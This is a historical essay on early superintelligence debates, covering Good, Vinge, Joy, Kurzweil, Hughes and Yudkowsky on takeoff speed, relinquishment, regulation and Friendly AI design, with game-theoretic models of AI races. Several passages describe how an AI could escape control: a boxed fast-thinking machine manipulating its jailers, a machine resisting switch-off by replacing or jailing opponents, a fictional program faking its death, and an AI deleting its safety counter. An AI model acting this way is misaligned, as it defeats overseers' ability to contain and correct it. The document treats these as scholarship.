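# Policy and technical work in early discussions of superintelligence and the singularity

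## What was being discussed, and by whom, before 2014

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. From the early 1990s to about 2014, a small circle of mathematicians, programmers, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers argued about whether machines would become superintelligent, how fast, and what anyone could do about it beforehand. Most treated the last question as the engineering problem of building a mind that would be good to people. Some wanted bans, licences, inspections or treaties, but many thought law could not help. Nearly everyone in the circle started from a few sentences that a British statistician published in 1965.

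### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician was Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.
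4. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the first machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The passage addresses safety only in the proviso at the end, which people who repeat the argument tend to leave out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso, which is odd because MIRI's main work was controlling such machines.

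Good was arguing for ultraintelligent machines rather than warning about them. He wrote in his first sentence that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. About four of his paper's fifty or so pages cover ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the rest is a theory of how groups of brain cells might store and recall meanings, which he thought a designer would need to understand first.

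*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the web forum Less Wrong, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper in which Good already advised giving machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good considered switching off the power as a remedy but rejected it, because the machine could recommend its own operators, replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually jailed. He also called for an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

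### What "emergent" meant

In Good's account, somebody sets out to build the first superintelligent machine. Later writers worried about emergent superintelligence, which arises from self-improvement, growing computing power or connected networks, possibly without anyone intending it.

The main text here is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. It lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that a person and a machine count as one mind, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which such intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

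Vinge judged that, of the projects that might lead to the Singularity, use of the Internet was advancing fastest and might get there first. Novelists had already written about machine intelligence developing across networks. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), which lukeprog includes in his timeline, a program spreads from computer to computer, learns to improve itself and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

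The other possibility Vinge imagined was an accident, in which researchers adjust a few settings on a model that has never shown any life and get a mind. How soon that could happen depended on how much computing power a mind takes, which nobody knew. He reported that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Most participants expected computers to match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

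These differences matter a good deal to lawmakers. An inspector can visit the builder of a self-improving machine in a laboratory, but a network has millions of owners, none of whom is building a mind. The staff of a laboratory that is about to create a mind by accident could truthfully tell an inspector that they are working on something else.

### Hard and soft takeoff

A hard takeoff is a rise to superintelligence too fast for institutions to respond, while a soft takeoff is slow enough that they can. In his 1993 essay, Vinge leaned heavily towards a hard takeoff, wondering what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

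Legislatures take years to pass a statute and longer to find out whether it works. In a hard takeoff, only rules already in force at the start could have any effect, and legislators would have written them without seeing the kind of system they were regulating. In a soft takeoff, governments could watch early systems, learn from accidents and amend the rules. People who expected a hard takeoff therefore had a reason to work on the design of the first machine, because its goals would already be in place when events moved too fast for anyone to respond.

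Answering critics in 1998, Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. But in mailing-list posts exchanged with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that same month, he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

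### The lists and institutes

That mailing list, Extropians, had started in 1991. Its members looked forward to life extension, mind uploading and molecular machines, and many held strong free-market views. According to lukeprog, hundreds of discussions on the list first raised ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Yudkowsky set up a second list, SL4, in the early 2000s for people who already took the Singularity for granted and wanted to argue about the details. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, attracted many of the same people.

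Organisations devoted to superintelligence itself came later. Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, and it took the name MIRI in 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave SIAI's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. From 2006 SIAI ran the Singularity Summits, which were public conferences.

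Very few people took part in these discussions, and the same names recur. The overview by Yudkowsky and colleagues has six authors: two from the institute, three visiting fellows and one with no stated affiliation. In 2013, MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a long dispute over the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson was a research associate of Bostrom's institute. The two had been arguing about takeoff speed since at least 1998.

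Academic philosophers took up the subject late. In 2010, Chalmers restated Good's argument for professional philosophers in *The Singularity*, which drew twenty-six articles in response. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about seven rejected it outright, and the rest fell in between, with more of them sympathetic than not.

### "Technical" and "policy"

In this history, a technical proposal concerns how to build the machine, and a developer has to act on it. A policy proposal, such as a law, ban, licence, inspection, treaty or condition on public money, concerns what people may do, and some authority has to enact or enforce it. A few ideas fall between the two, such as Good's association or a developer's voluntary promise.

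Three policy terms recur. Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology. Selective support means influencing the future by speeding up the technology one prefers and leaving the others unrestricted. A compute threshold, which came much later, is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Relinquishment is the oldest of the three. In 1863, Samuel Butler demanded the destruction of every machine. His is the first of the thirteen entries in lukeprog's timeline, which runs to 1993, and the only one that recommends a general prohibition.

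Before 2014, "technical" work on superintelligence meant theorizing about how to design a mind, with almost no experiments, because no machine was capable enough to experiment on. The leading example was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay benevolent even when it rewrites itself. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines what return a mind would get from reinvesting its intelligence in making itself smarter. The paper includes a chapter on "three steps toward formality" and ends by describing its subject as an open problem.

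This work could equally be called philosophy, and Chalmers used the word "philosophical" in his subtitle. Good had seen the overlap in 1982. An ethical machine seemed to require answers that philosophers had failed to find in 2,500 years, so he suggested that perhaps we should build the machine first and ask it for them.

Writers who favoured technical work also doubted some technical measures. Drexler thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely, but Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to plan for every half minute of the jailers' time, and would eventually offer them helpful advice that also set him free. *Why We Need Friendly AI* repeats the doubt and adds that confinement might only postpone the danger.

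### Thirteen comments on Vinge

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects comments on Vinge's idea from thirteen people, including Hanson, and Vinge's reply to each. Hanson had invited thirty-four people to comment. Good, Drexler, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson were among those who did not. Two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list followed Vinge's replies.

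Speed was one big subject. Hanson took aim at the third step of Good's argument, and some invented figures make his point easier to see. Suppose an engineer can redesign herself to be 1 per cent smarter, and the job takes a month. If the next 1 per cent is equally hard, she finishes it in 1/1.01 of a month, and the one after that in 1/1.01². The total is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months,

by which time she has made infinitely many improvements. That is an explosion. But let each improvement be 1 per cent harder than the last, and every step takes a full month, so she improves at a steady rate. Make each one 2 per cent harder and she slows down. Hanson thought that the work does get harder, since people pick the easy gains first. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades, he pointed out, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) had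 not sped up.

Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, had a simpler objection. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. He also thought that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slow organisations, and he predicted a "Surge" instead of a Singularity. Neither objection rules out a hard takeoff, but they show that the argument for one needs a premise about how quickly the problems get harder, which Good's four steps leave out.

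Vinge said the most frequent complaint was about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about life after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good version, whether by design or by law. He believed that the values of the first superintelligence would shape everything afterwards, and that its creators could influence those values. Hal Finney, a programmer, added on the list that butterflies understand almost nothing about people but still know to keep away from them. In reply, Vinge kept his intuition but defended only the milder claim that progress after the Singularity would be harder to understand than progress before it.

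As for law and government, none of the thirteen proposed a statute, an agency or a treaty for AI. Four came somewhere near the subject:

- David Brin, a novelist, discussed democracy and public accountability, and listed as one possible future a retreat into a traditional society that discourages such research.
- Anders Sandberg noted that the United States had failed to control nuclear weapons development worldwide, though the nuclear powers later managed to discourage their spread. He was arguing that no single inventor would end up dominating everyone else.
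- Alexander Chislenko wanted safeguards and balancing mechanisms, so long as nobody had to coerce anyone.
- Michael Nielsen, a physicist, doubted that one could say much about how political institutions would evolve.

Hanson had asked for criticism of a concept, which gave commenters no particular reason to propose a remedy and explains some of this silence. Still, Vinge's essay had dismissed legal prohibition in a few sentences, and none of the thirteen responded to that. Yudkowsky, still a teenager, went further than Vinge and wrote that the Singularity happens to every civilisation that survives long enough. He warned that his first loyalty was to the Singularity and not to humanity, a position he later abandoned.

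In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build superintelligence. Each spies on the other and is convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently. The race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might be an extinction event, and he did not suggest how to prevent it.

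## Vinge in 1993 and Joy in 2000: could superintelligence be forbidden?

Novelists had imagined laws against thinking machines, as Frank Herbert did in *Dune*, but Vinge thought such a law would fail. His reasoning runs as follows, with a step he left unstated written out as number 3:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so attractive that people will pursue it even if every government understands the danger and is in "deadly fear" of it.
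3. No law or custom binds everyone who could make the advance.
4. A law therefore restrains only the people who obey it, and "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
5. So if the Singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge's word "every" covers each improvement along the way, not just a final forbidden machine. Each one brings its own advantage, so a legislature would have to outlaw something useful and apparently harmless long before anything dangerous existed. But the argument also needs the unstated step, and Vinge gave no evidence for it. He did not discuss treaties, inspections or penalties, which are meant to bind all the competitors at once.

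Vinge applied the same reasoning to a technical safeguard, the rules built into the minds of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to stop them from harming people. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the unrestricted one. This is a problem for anyone who cites him as a reason to work on design instead of law, because a careful designer faces the same competitors as a law-abiding country. Vinge's argument applies to both unless the safe machine is just as capable or is built first.

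### What Vinge proposed instead

Vinge wrote that people still had the freedom to establish the Singularity's "initial conditions". He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and admitted that the right push might not be obvious.

Vinge suggested intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people smarter instead of building a separate mind. He expected this to be much easier than pure AI, because the human brain already solves the hardest problems. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as advise them. In the longer term, he imagined links between nerves and chips, and experiments that would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He was recommending selective support for this kind of work, without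 cutting funding for AI.

In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his essay for *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he had hoped amplifying human intelligence would turn out to be clearly safer, but that it had not. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, he suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

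### Joy's case for relinquishment

The best-known argument for a ban came seven years later from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted an argument that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines would decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide".

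The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. Joy first aired his worries in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. The academy later printed the talk as *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, and *Wired* magazine published the long version in April 2000.

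Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a device that doubled its numbers every hour would go from one copy to almost seventeen million in a day. He also thought these technologies would be easier to obtain than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected that a small group could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. While governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, companies were developing the new technologies for profit.

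Joy expected personal computers to be a million times more powerful by 2030, which he thought might be enough for an intelligent robot. He called it a "small step" from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He said little about self-improvement or the goals such a robot would have.

Joy considered and rejected defences. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the whole biosphere, but Joy feared that it would attack the biosphere. He thought that shields against robots and engineered organisms would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. That left relinquishment, by which he meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

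Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. It becomes harder, he reasoned, the more a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one. Nuclear weapons had been fairly easy in this respect, since military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and tests gave off radioactivity. Nothing similar would give away a robotics laboratory. He therefore wanted:

- inspections modelled on those for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in physical facilities;
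- new protection for intellectual property, so that companies could open their work to inspectors without losing it to rivals;
- a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, similar to the Hippocratic oath;
- whistleblowers willing to report violations at high personal cost.

Joy cited as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He also acknowledged that the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, was never adopted, and that the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

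Joy did not list the research that would have to stop, or say who would decide or what would happen to a country that refused.

### The replies to Joy

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often defended Joy against sceptics, but he disagreed about how much technology to give up. He argued that nanotechnology is where the general trend towards smaller devices leads, and that countless projects with different goals contribute to it. In his view, giving up the whole field would deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He also shared Vinge's premise about competition, calling a retreat from technological progress "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

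Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular designs and leaves the rest of the field alone. He gave two examples:

- The Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment.
- Replicating devices could be forbidden to carry their own instructions. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the Broadcast Architecture, each device has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so the operator can stop the copying by withholding them.

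Kurzweil also proposed oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. His proposal answers Vinge, because a manufacturer who can build nearly the same product more safely loses little by obeying. But both examples come from nanotechnology. Kurzweil named no design that AI researchers should give up, and a superintelligence that depended on a central server might find a way around that dependence. He took a similar position before Congress in 2003. Yudkowsky published his own reply to Joy in 2001.

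Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In remarks that the Foresight Institute quoted in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that people still cannot tell whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance. The difficulty is real, but it applies just as much to a decision to go ahead with a technology.

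John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his argument. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) recalls that enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and antiproliferation treaties slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of the reply, adds that as late as 1974 experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, and the country ended up with around 100. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until a modified corn called StarLink turned up where it should not have been. Its maker had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, and dealing with the contamination was costing hundreds of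 millions.

These cases count against Vinge's first two premises. An advance can look irresistible to engineers and still prove unprofitable once consumers, courts and neighbours react. Brown and Duguid added that people can act on a warning and so prevent what it predicts. But the reactions they described took years, which only a soft takeoff would allow, and some followed visible accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

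Brown and Duguid answered the worry about self-replication by arguing that replicators depend on an environment, which people can change. A computer user can disconnect from the network or switch the machine off. This approach works against weeds and viruses, but it might not work against the confined, fast-thinking machine Vinge described. Brown and Duguid did not expect such a machine soon. They judged computer science to be almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, an assessment that is now badly out of date.

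James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, looked for an alternative to both bans and trusting scientists or governments to police themselves. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) accepted that the dangers Joy described were real but gave three reasons against relinquishment. First, governments would not give up technologies with such valuable peaceful uses. Second, researchers need to work with dangerous technology to develop defences against people who ignore a ban. Third, giving up the means to fight natural threats such as new diseases or asteroid impacts might cause more deaths than it prevented.

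Hughes wanted transnational agencies with powers of surveillance and verification, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. They would have to exist before the threat did, because learning from accidents, as regulators usually do with cars and drugs, could be fatal. He also wanted governments to tax the companies involved and spend the money on technical work on safe design, but he doubted that an unalterable moral code for AI would succeed any better than moral education does for people.

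### Vinge's argument as a game

Vinge was describing a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. For example, two states, A and B, could each build a superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
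| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same goes for B. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. If A forbids building at home, its payoff falls from 1 to 0 while B's rises from 1 to 5. With these payoffs, Vinge is right about a law in one country.

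He also claimed that fear would make no difference. Suppose both states come to believe that a superintelligence might destroy them both, whoever builds it. Let the expected loss, which is the probability of disaster multiplied by the damage, be 3 for each state. Subtracting it wherever somebody builds gives:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

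A now prefers to hold back if B does, since 3 is better than 2. But if B builds, A still prefers to build, since A faces the disaster anyway and −2 is better than −3. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Let *r* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*r* − 3(1 − *r*) = 6*r* − 3 to A, and building is worth 2*r* − 2(1 − *r*) = 4*r* − 2, so A holds back if *r* is more than one half.

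The greater the fear, the less trust is needed. For an expected loss *L* above 2, holding back is the better choice when *r* > 1/(*L* − 1). If the expected loss is 5, the chance that B will hold back must be more than one in four. If it is 2 or less, no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice.

However, both states have to share the belief. If B thinks the danger is nonsense, B will build, and a frightened A that knows this will build too. But if a second project makes disaster more likely, perhaps because the two are racing, and this adds more than 1 to the expected loss of 3, A does better to hold back whatever B does. Vinge was therefore too quick to say that progress would continue even if all governments were terrified.

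Verification can work without any fear of the machine. Go back to the first table and suppose that A and B sign a treaty. Inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*, and when they do, the other side starts building as well, so that each gets 1. Cheating is then worth

5(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 5 − 4*d*,

which is more than 3 only if *d* is less than one half. A sanction that costs a detected cheat another 4 points lowers the necessary detection rate to one quarter. But the inspectors have to be in time. In a hard takeoff, they might find the project when nobody could punish its owner any more, and a heavier penalty would not help.

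The table also has only two players, while Joy expected many small groups to have the necessary knowledge. If each group independently has a 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 98 per cent for two groups, 37 per cent for a hundred and under 1 per cent for five hundred. Joy's account of why the new technologies are so dangerous is therefore a strong argument against his remedy, relinquishment. Max More made this objection in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), where he asked how anyone would stop every company, government and hidden group in the world. He considered relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia". He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

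### The arms-control record

Joy and More drew on the same half-century of arms control. Joy's best example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally. A player in the first table would never do that, but the table does not fit this case because the reward for building the weapons was small. By Joy's account, the Americans concluded that the weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy, so an American programme would end up arming America's enemies. A state that expected superintelligence to bring it permanent victory would have no such reason to stop, unless it feared the machine itself.

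The convention that followed also shows what happens when *d* is close to zero. As Hughes pointed out, the treaty had no means of investigation, and the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their programmes. Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add inspections, but in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the proposed protocol, citing commercial secrets and biodefence research. (Hughes wrote that the United States withdrew from the convention, but it stayed in.) Proprietary information was an obstacle, as Joy had expected, even for a weapon that almost nobody openly defended.

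The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence both for and against the idea that a dangerous technology can be forbidden. The early plan for international control failed, and under the arms-reduction treaties of the early 1990s neither Washington nor Moscow would let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Hughes nevertheless credited the International Atomic Energy Agency with some slight progress, because it monitors peaceful nuclear work while looking for hidden weapons programmes. Only a few states have the bomb, and many others could have built it but have not. This looks like success if delay is useful or the world can survive a few exceptions, but Vinge and Joy both feared technologies for which one exception might be disastrous.

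The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the most useful precedent, although Joy gave it only one clause and Hughes didn't discuss it. It bans a whole class of weapons but lets the chemical industry continue, and it requires inspections of the industry's plants. That is closer to Kurzweil's narrow limits than to giving up a branch of knowledge. Joy and Kurzweil agreed on one narrow limit in 2005, when they jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements to limit such publications.

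Nobody in this exchange could say what an inspector would look for in AI research. Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to such research, and that surveillance would therefore have to extend throughout the world's information infrastructure. He suggested that groups that fight computer viruses could work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for "self-willed information architectures", but he did not explain how they would recognise one. He conceded that his call for powerful transnational agencies might sound as quixotic as Joy's proposal to abolish the technologies.

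## The Singularity Institute's case against regulation, 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written on behalf of SIAI, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a nearly book-length account of what a safe AI looks like. Inspectors of AI research would need such an account, but he concluded that no inspector could enforce it.

He circulated a draft in April 2001 and launched the finished version on 15 June. Policy takes up about 12 of the 214 pages of main text. The table of contents in his April announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, lists policy at 34 of about 740 kilobytes. He marked his verdicts in the headings, with a minus sign after "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign after "Selective support". Most of the book is about designing an AI's goals, and his objections to regulation make little sense without that design.

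### What Yudkowsky wanted to build

Yudkowsky said that almost everyone who discussed safe AI imagined using rules to restrain a machine that wanted power. He called this the adversarial attitude. He argued that humans want dominance because they evolved to, but that a machine would not develop this desire by itself. He also wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," since no rule would hold a self-improving machine for long if it turned against people.

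Yudkowsky therefore wanted an AI that would help to keep itself friendly. It would treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what those goals should be. If a programmer typed "You have been Fierndly" and then corrected the spelling, the AI should learn that what she meant matters more than what she typed. Later it should learn that her intentions can also be mistaken. Eventually it should be able to recognize that she designed its whole goal system badly, and help her repair it. Such an AI could rewrite any part of itself, including its goals, which he considered a safety feature.

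### Why delay looked dangerous

Before judging any policy, Yudkowsky compared the skill needed to build an AI with the skill needed to make it friendly. A researcher with a slow computer has to understand intelligence extremely well to build an AI. Faster computers make up for gaps in understanding, so building one takes less skill as chips improve. But friendliness depends on design and understanding, and he saw no obvious way for extra computing power to make it easier to achieve.

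In an invented example, making an AI friendly takes a skill of 100, while building any AI takes 120 today and 4 points less each year. For the first five years, anyone who can build an AI is also skilled enough to make it friendly. After ten years, building one takes only 80, so people with a skill between 80 and 100 can build an AI but not a friendly one. Yudkowsky expected that any good hacker might eventually be able to build an AI. He thought somebody might even build one by accident, given a thousand times the power of a human brain in one machine or a million times across a network. He concluded that the best time for Friendly AI was shortly after computers first became fast enough for any AI.

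This is a good reason not to postpone work on friendliness, but a weaker reason not to postpone AI in general, because researchers could use the delay to learn. If ten years of theory reduced the skill needed to make an AI friendly from 100 to 70, everyone who could build an AI in year ten could also make it safe. Yudkowsky distinguished between inventing a theory of friendliness and applying one, but did not consider a pause in which researchers worked on the theory. He expected any ban on AI to cripple academic discussion of friendliness as well.

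He also saw nanotechnology as a reason for haste. He argued that AI is the only dangerous technology that can have a conscience, so a Friendly AI could do much more to help people survive nanotechnology than nanotechnology could do to help them survive AI.

Eugene Leitl, who took Joy's side on a mailing list, asked why people could not simply wait until they were ready. In his reply, *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that people who cannot tolerate any risk to humanity's survival end up choosing badly. They will prefer a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to a certain risk of 20 per cent. But the gamble is about three times as dangerous:

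0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 per cent.

If relinquishment succeeds with probability *p*, the risk is 60(1 − *p*) per cent, which is below the original 20 per cent only when *p* is more than two thirds. This condition is demanding only because Yudkowsky assumed that a failed attempt would triple the danger to 60 per cent, since rogue groups would then build the technology in secret. If a failed attempt left the risk at 20 per cent, even a 1 per cent chance of success would reduce it. He invented the numbers to illustrate a mistake in reasoning.

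He also answered Vinge's point that competition favours the least careful builder. He expected friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the project. A careless competitor would then save at most about 9 per cent of the total work (0.1 out of 1.1), and differences in money and talent would matter far more. But if computers became so powerful that people could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it, he expected friendliness to become the largest part of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, but not a hundred.

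### Regulation

Yudkowsky began by saying that he did not want Congress to pass his book into law. His main worry was that legislators would choose the wrong rules. He had heard many proposals for compulsory design features, all for something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like the laws Asimov's robots obey. He expected Congress to like such rules and to see an AI's ability to examine its own goals as a loophole. The law would then forbid the features he thought made an AI safe. His only evidence was the proposals he had heard, which he did not identify, and he discussed no bill, hearing or agency.

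Yudkowsky also thought that a safeguard already existed, since the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem. He argued that a review board of eminent scientists would help only if at least one leading project understood friendliness less well than the board did, and that in the meantime the board would impose its ideas on all the others. He described the trade-off fairly, but it supports having a board more than he allowed. He believed that a single unfriendly superintelligence at large on the Internet would mean the loss of everything. If so, the main worry is the least competent leading project, which a board could improve.

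He thought official approval would harm even a good theory. He expected to keep improving his own, and he thought that once a government adopted any theory, political influence would replace free argument. He also objected on ethical grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as a principle as soon as a second person says it.

He did not completely rule out regulation. He wrote that Congress might come to understand the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before anyone relied on it. He preferred informal pressure on developers from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing and who had lists of design features and test problems to help them judge.

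### Rules an inspector can check

Yudkowsky's most original objection was about verification, and he made it by comparing AI with nanotechnology. He was a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, according to its notice *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, and hoped to discuss his draft at its gathering that April. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Joy was among the people who discussed them in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The version of June 2000 has several rules about the design of devices that copy themselves:

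- A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and the device cannot mutate.
- Copying should leave an audit trail.
- A device can depend on an artificial fuel that does not exist in nature.
- A device can have a date built in on which it stops working.

Nobody had built such a device, but an inspector who had one could check whether it followed these rules. Yudkowsky quoted the encryption rule and agreed that it would be relatively easy to verify.

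He thought that an AI inspector could also verify some things with more difficulty, such as whether the program treats its programmers' statements as evidence. But the inspector could not tell whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their morality to the AI, or whether the AI and its makers really shared a purpose. He compared the problem to a law requiring modular code, meaning code divided into well-separated parts. Programmers who understand modularity already write that way, and the law would lead the rest to write code that only looks modular. He noted that AI had a history of such imitations, including programs advertised as having the architecture of the human brain whose simulated neurons were cruder than an earthworm's.

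Yudkowsky therefore believed that nobody could write a law that a court could objectively enforce and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. This is probably true, but a guarantee is a high standard for a law. Speed limits do not guarantee that nobody dies on the road. The Foresight Institute expected enforcement of its own guidelines to be "inherently imperfect" but still thought that random inspections with swift penalties might be better than the alternatives. Its group shared Yudkowsky's doubts about prohibition, because a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. The group endorsed no treaty, but it wanted the guidelines to become specific enough to enforce by law, possibly with certified laboratories and legal penalties. A later version of the guidelines lets organisations score their own compliance.

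Yudkowsky's book even contains a rule that an inspector could check. He wanted every self-improving program to count its own improvements. If a program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day and the counter registers 50,000 within 24 hours, the program should alert its programmers and stop improving. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. He called this a fairly mundane programming job and recommended it whether or not the builders were aiming at general intelligence, but he did not suggest requiring it by law. He admitted that the counter would miss a machine that made a few very large improvements, and that an advanced AI might delete it unless the AI understood why it was there. Still, he thought it would reduce a small risk with very little effort.

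### Relinquishment

Yudkowsky objected to Joy's repeated claim that "we" must give up these technologies, because humanity has no "we" that can decide such a thing. If humanity could make such decisions collectively, he argued, it could have ended world hunger, a much easier task. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would still get faster, putting AI within reach of countries that had refused to join, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker in a basement. Finally, AI might emerge without anyone intending it.

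He allowed that some technologies are different. A public backlash might keep human cloning rare, secret and expensive, and opponents could reasonably call that a success even if a few people cloned themselves. But stopping AI would require that nobody anywhere ever develop it, even once. He challenged anyone who claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing to try first with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

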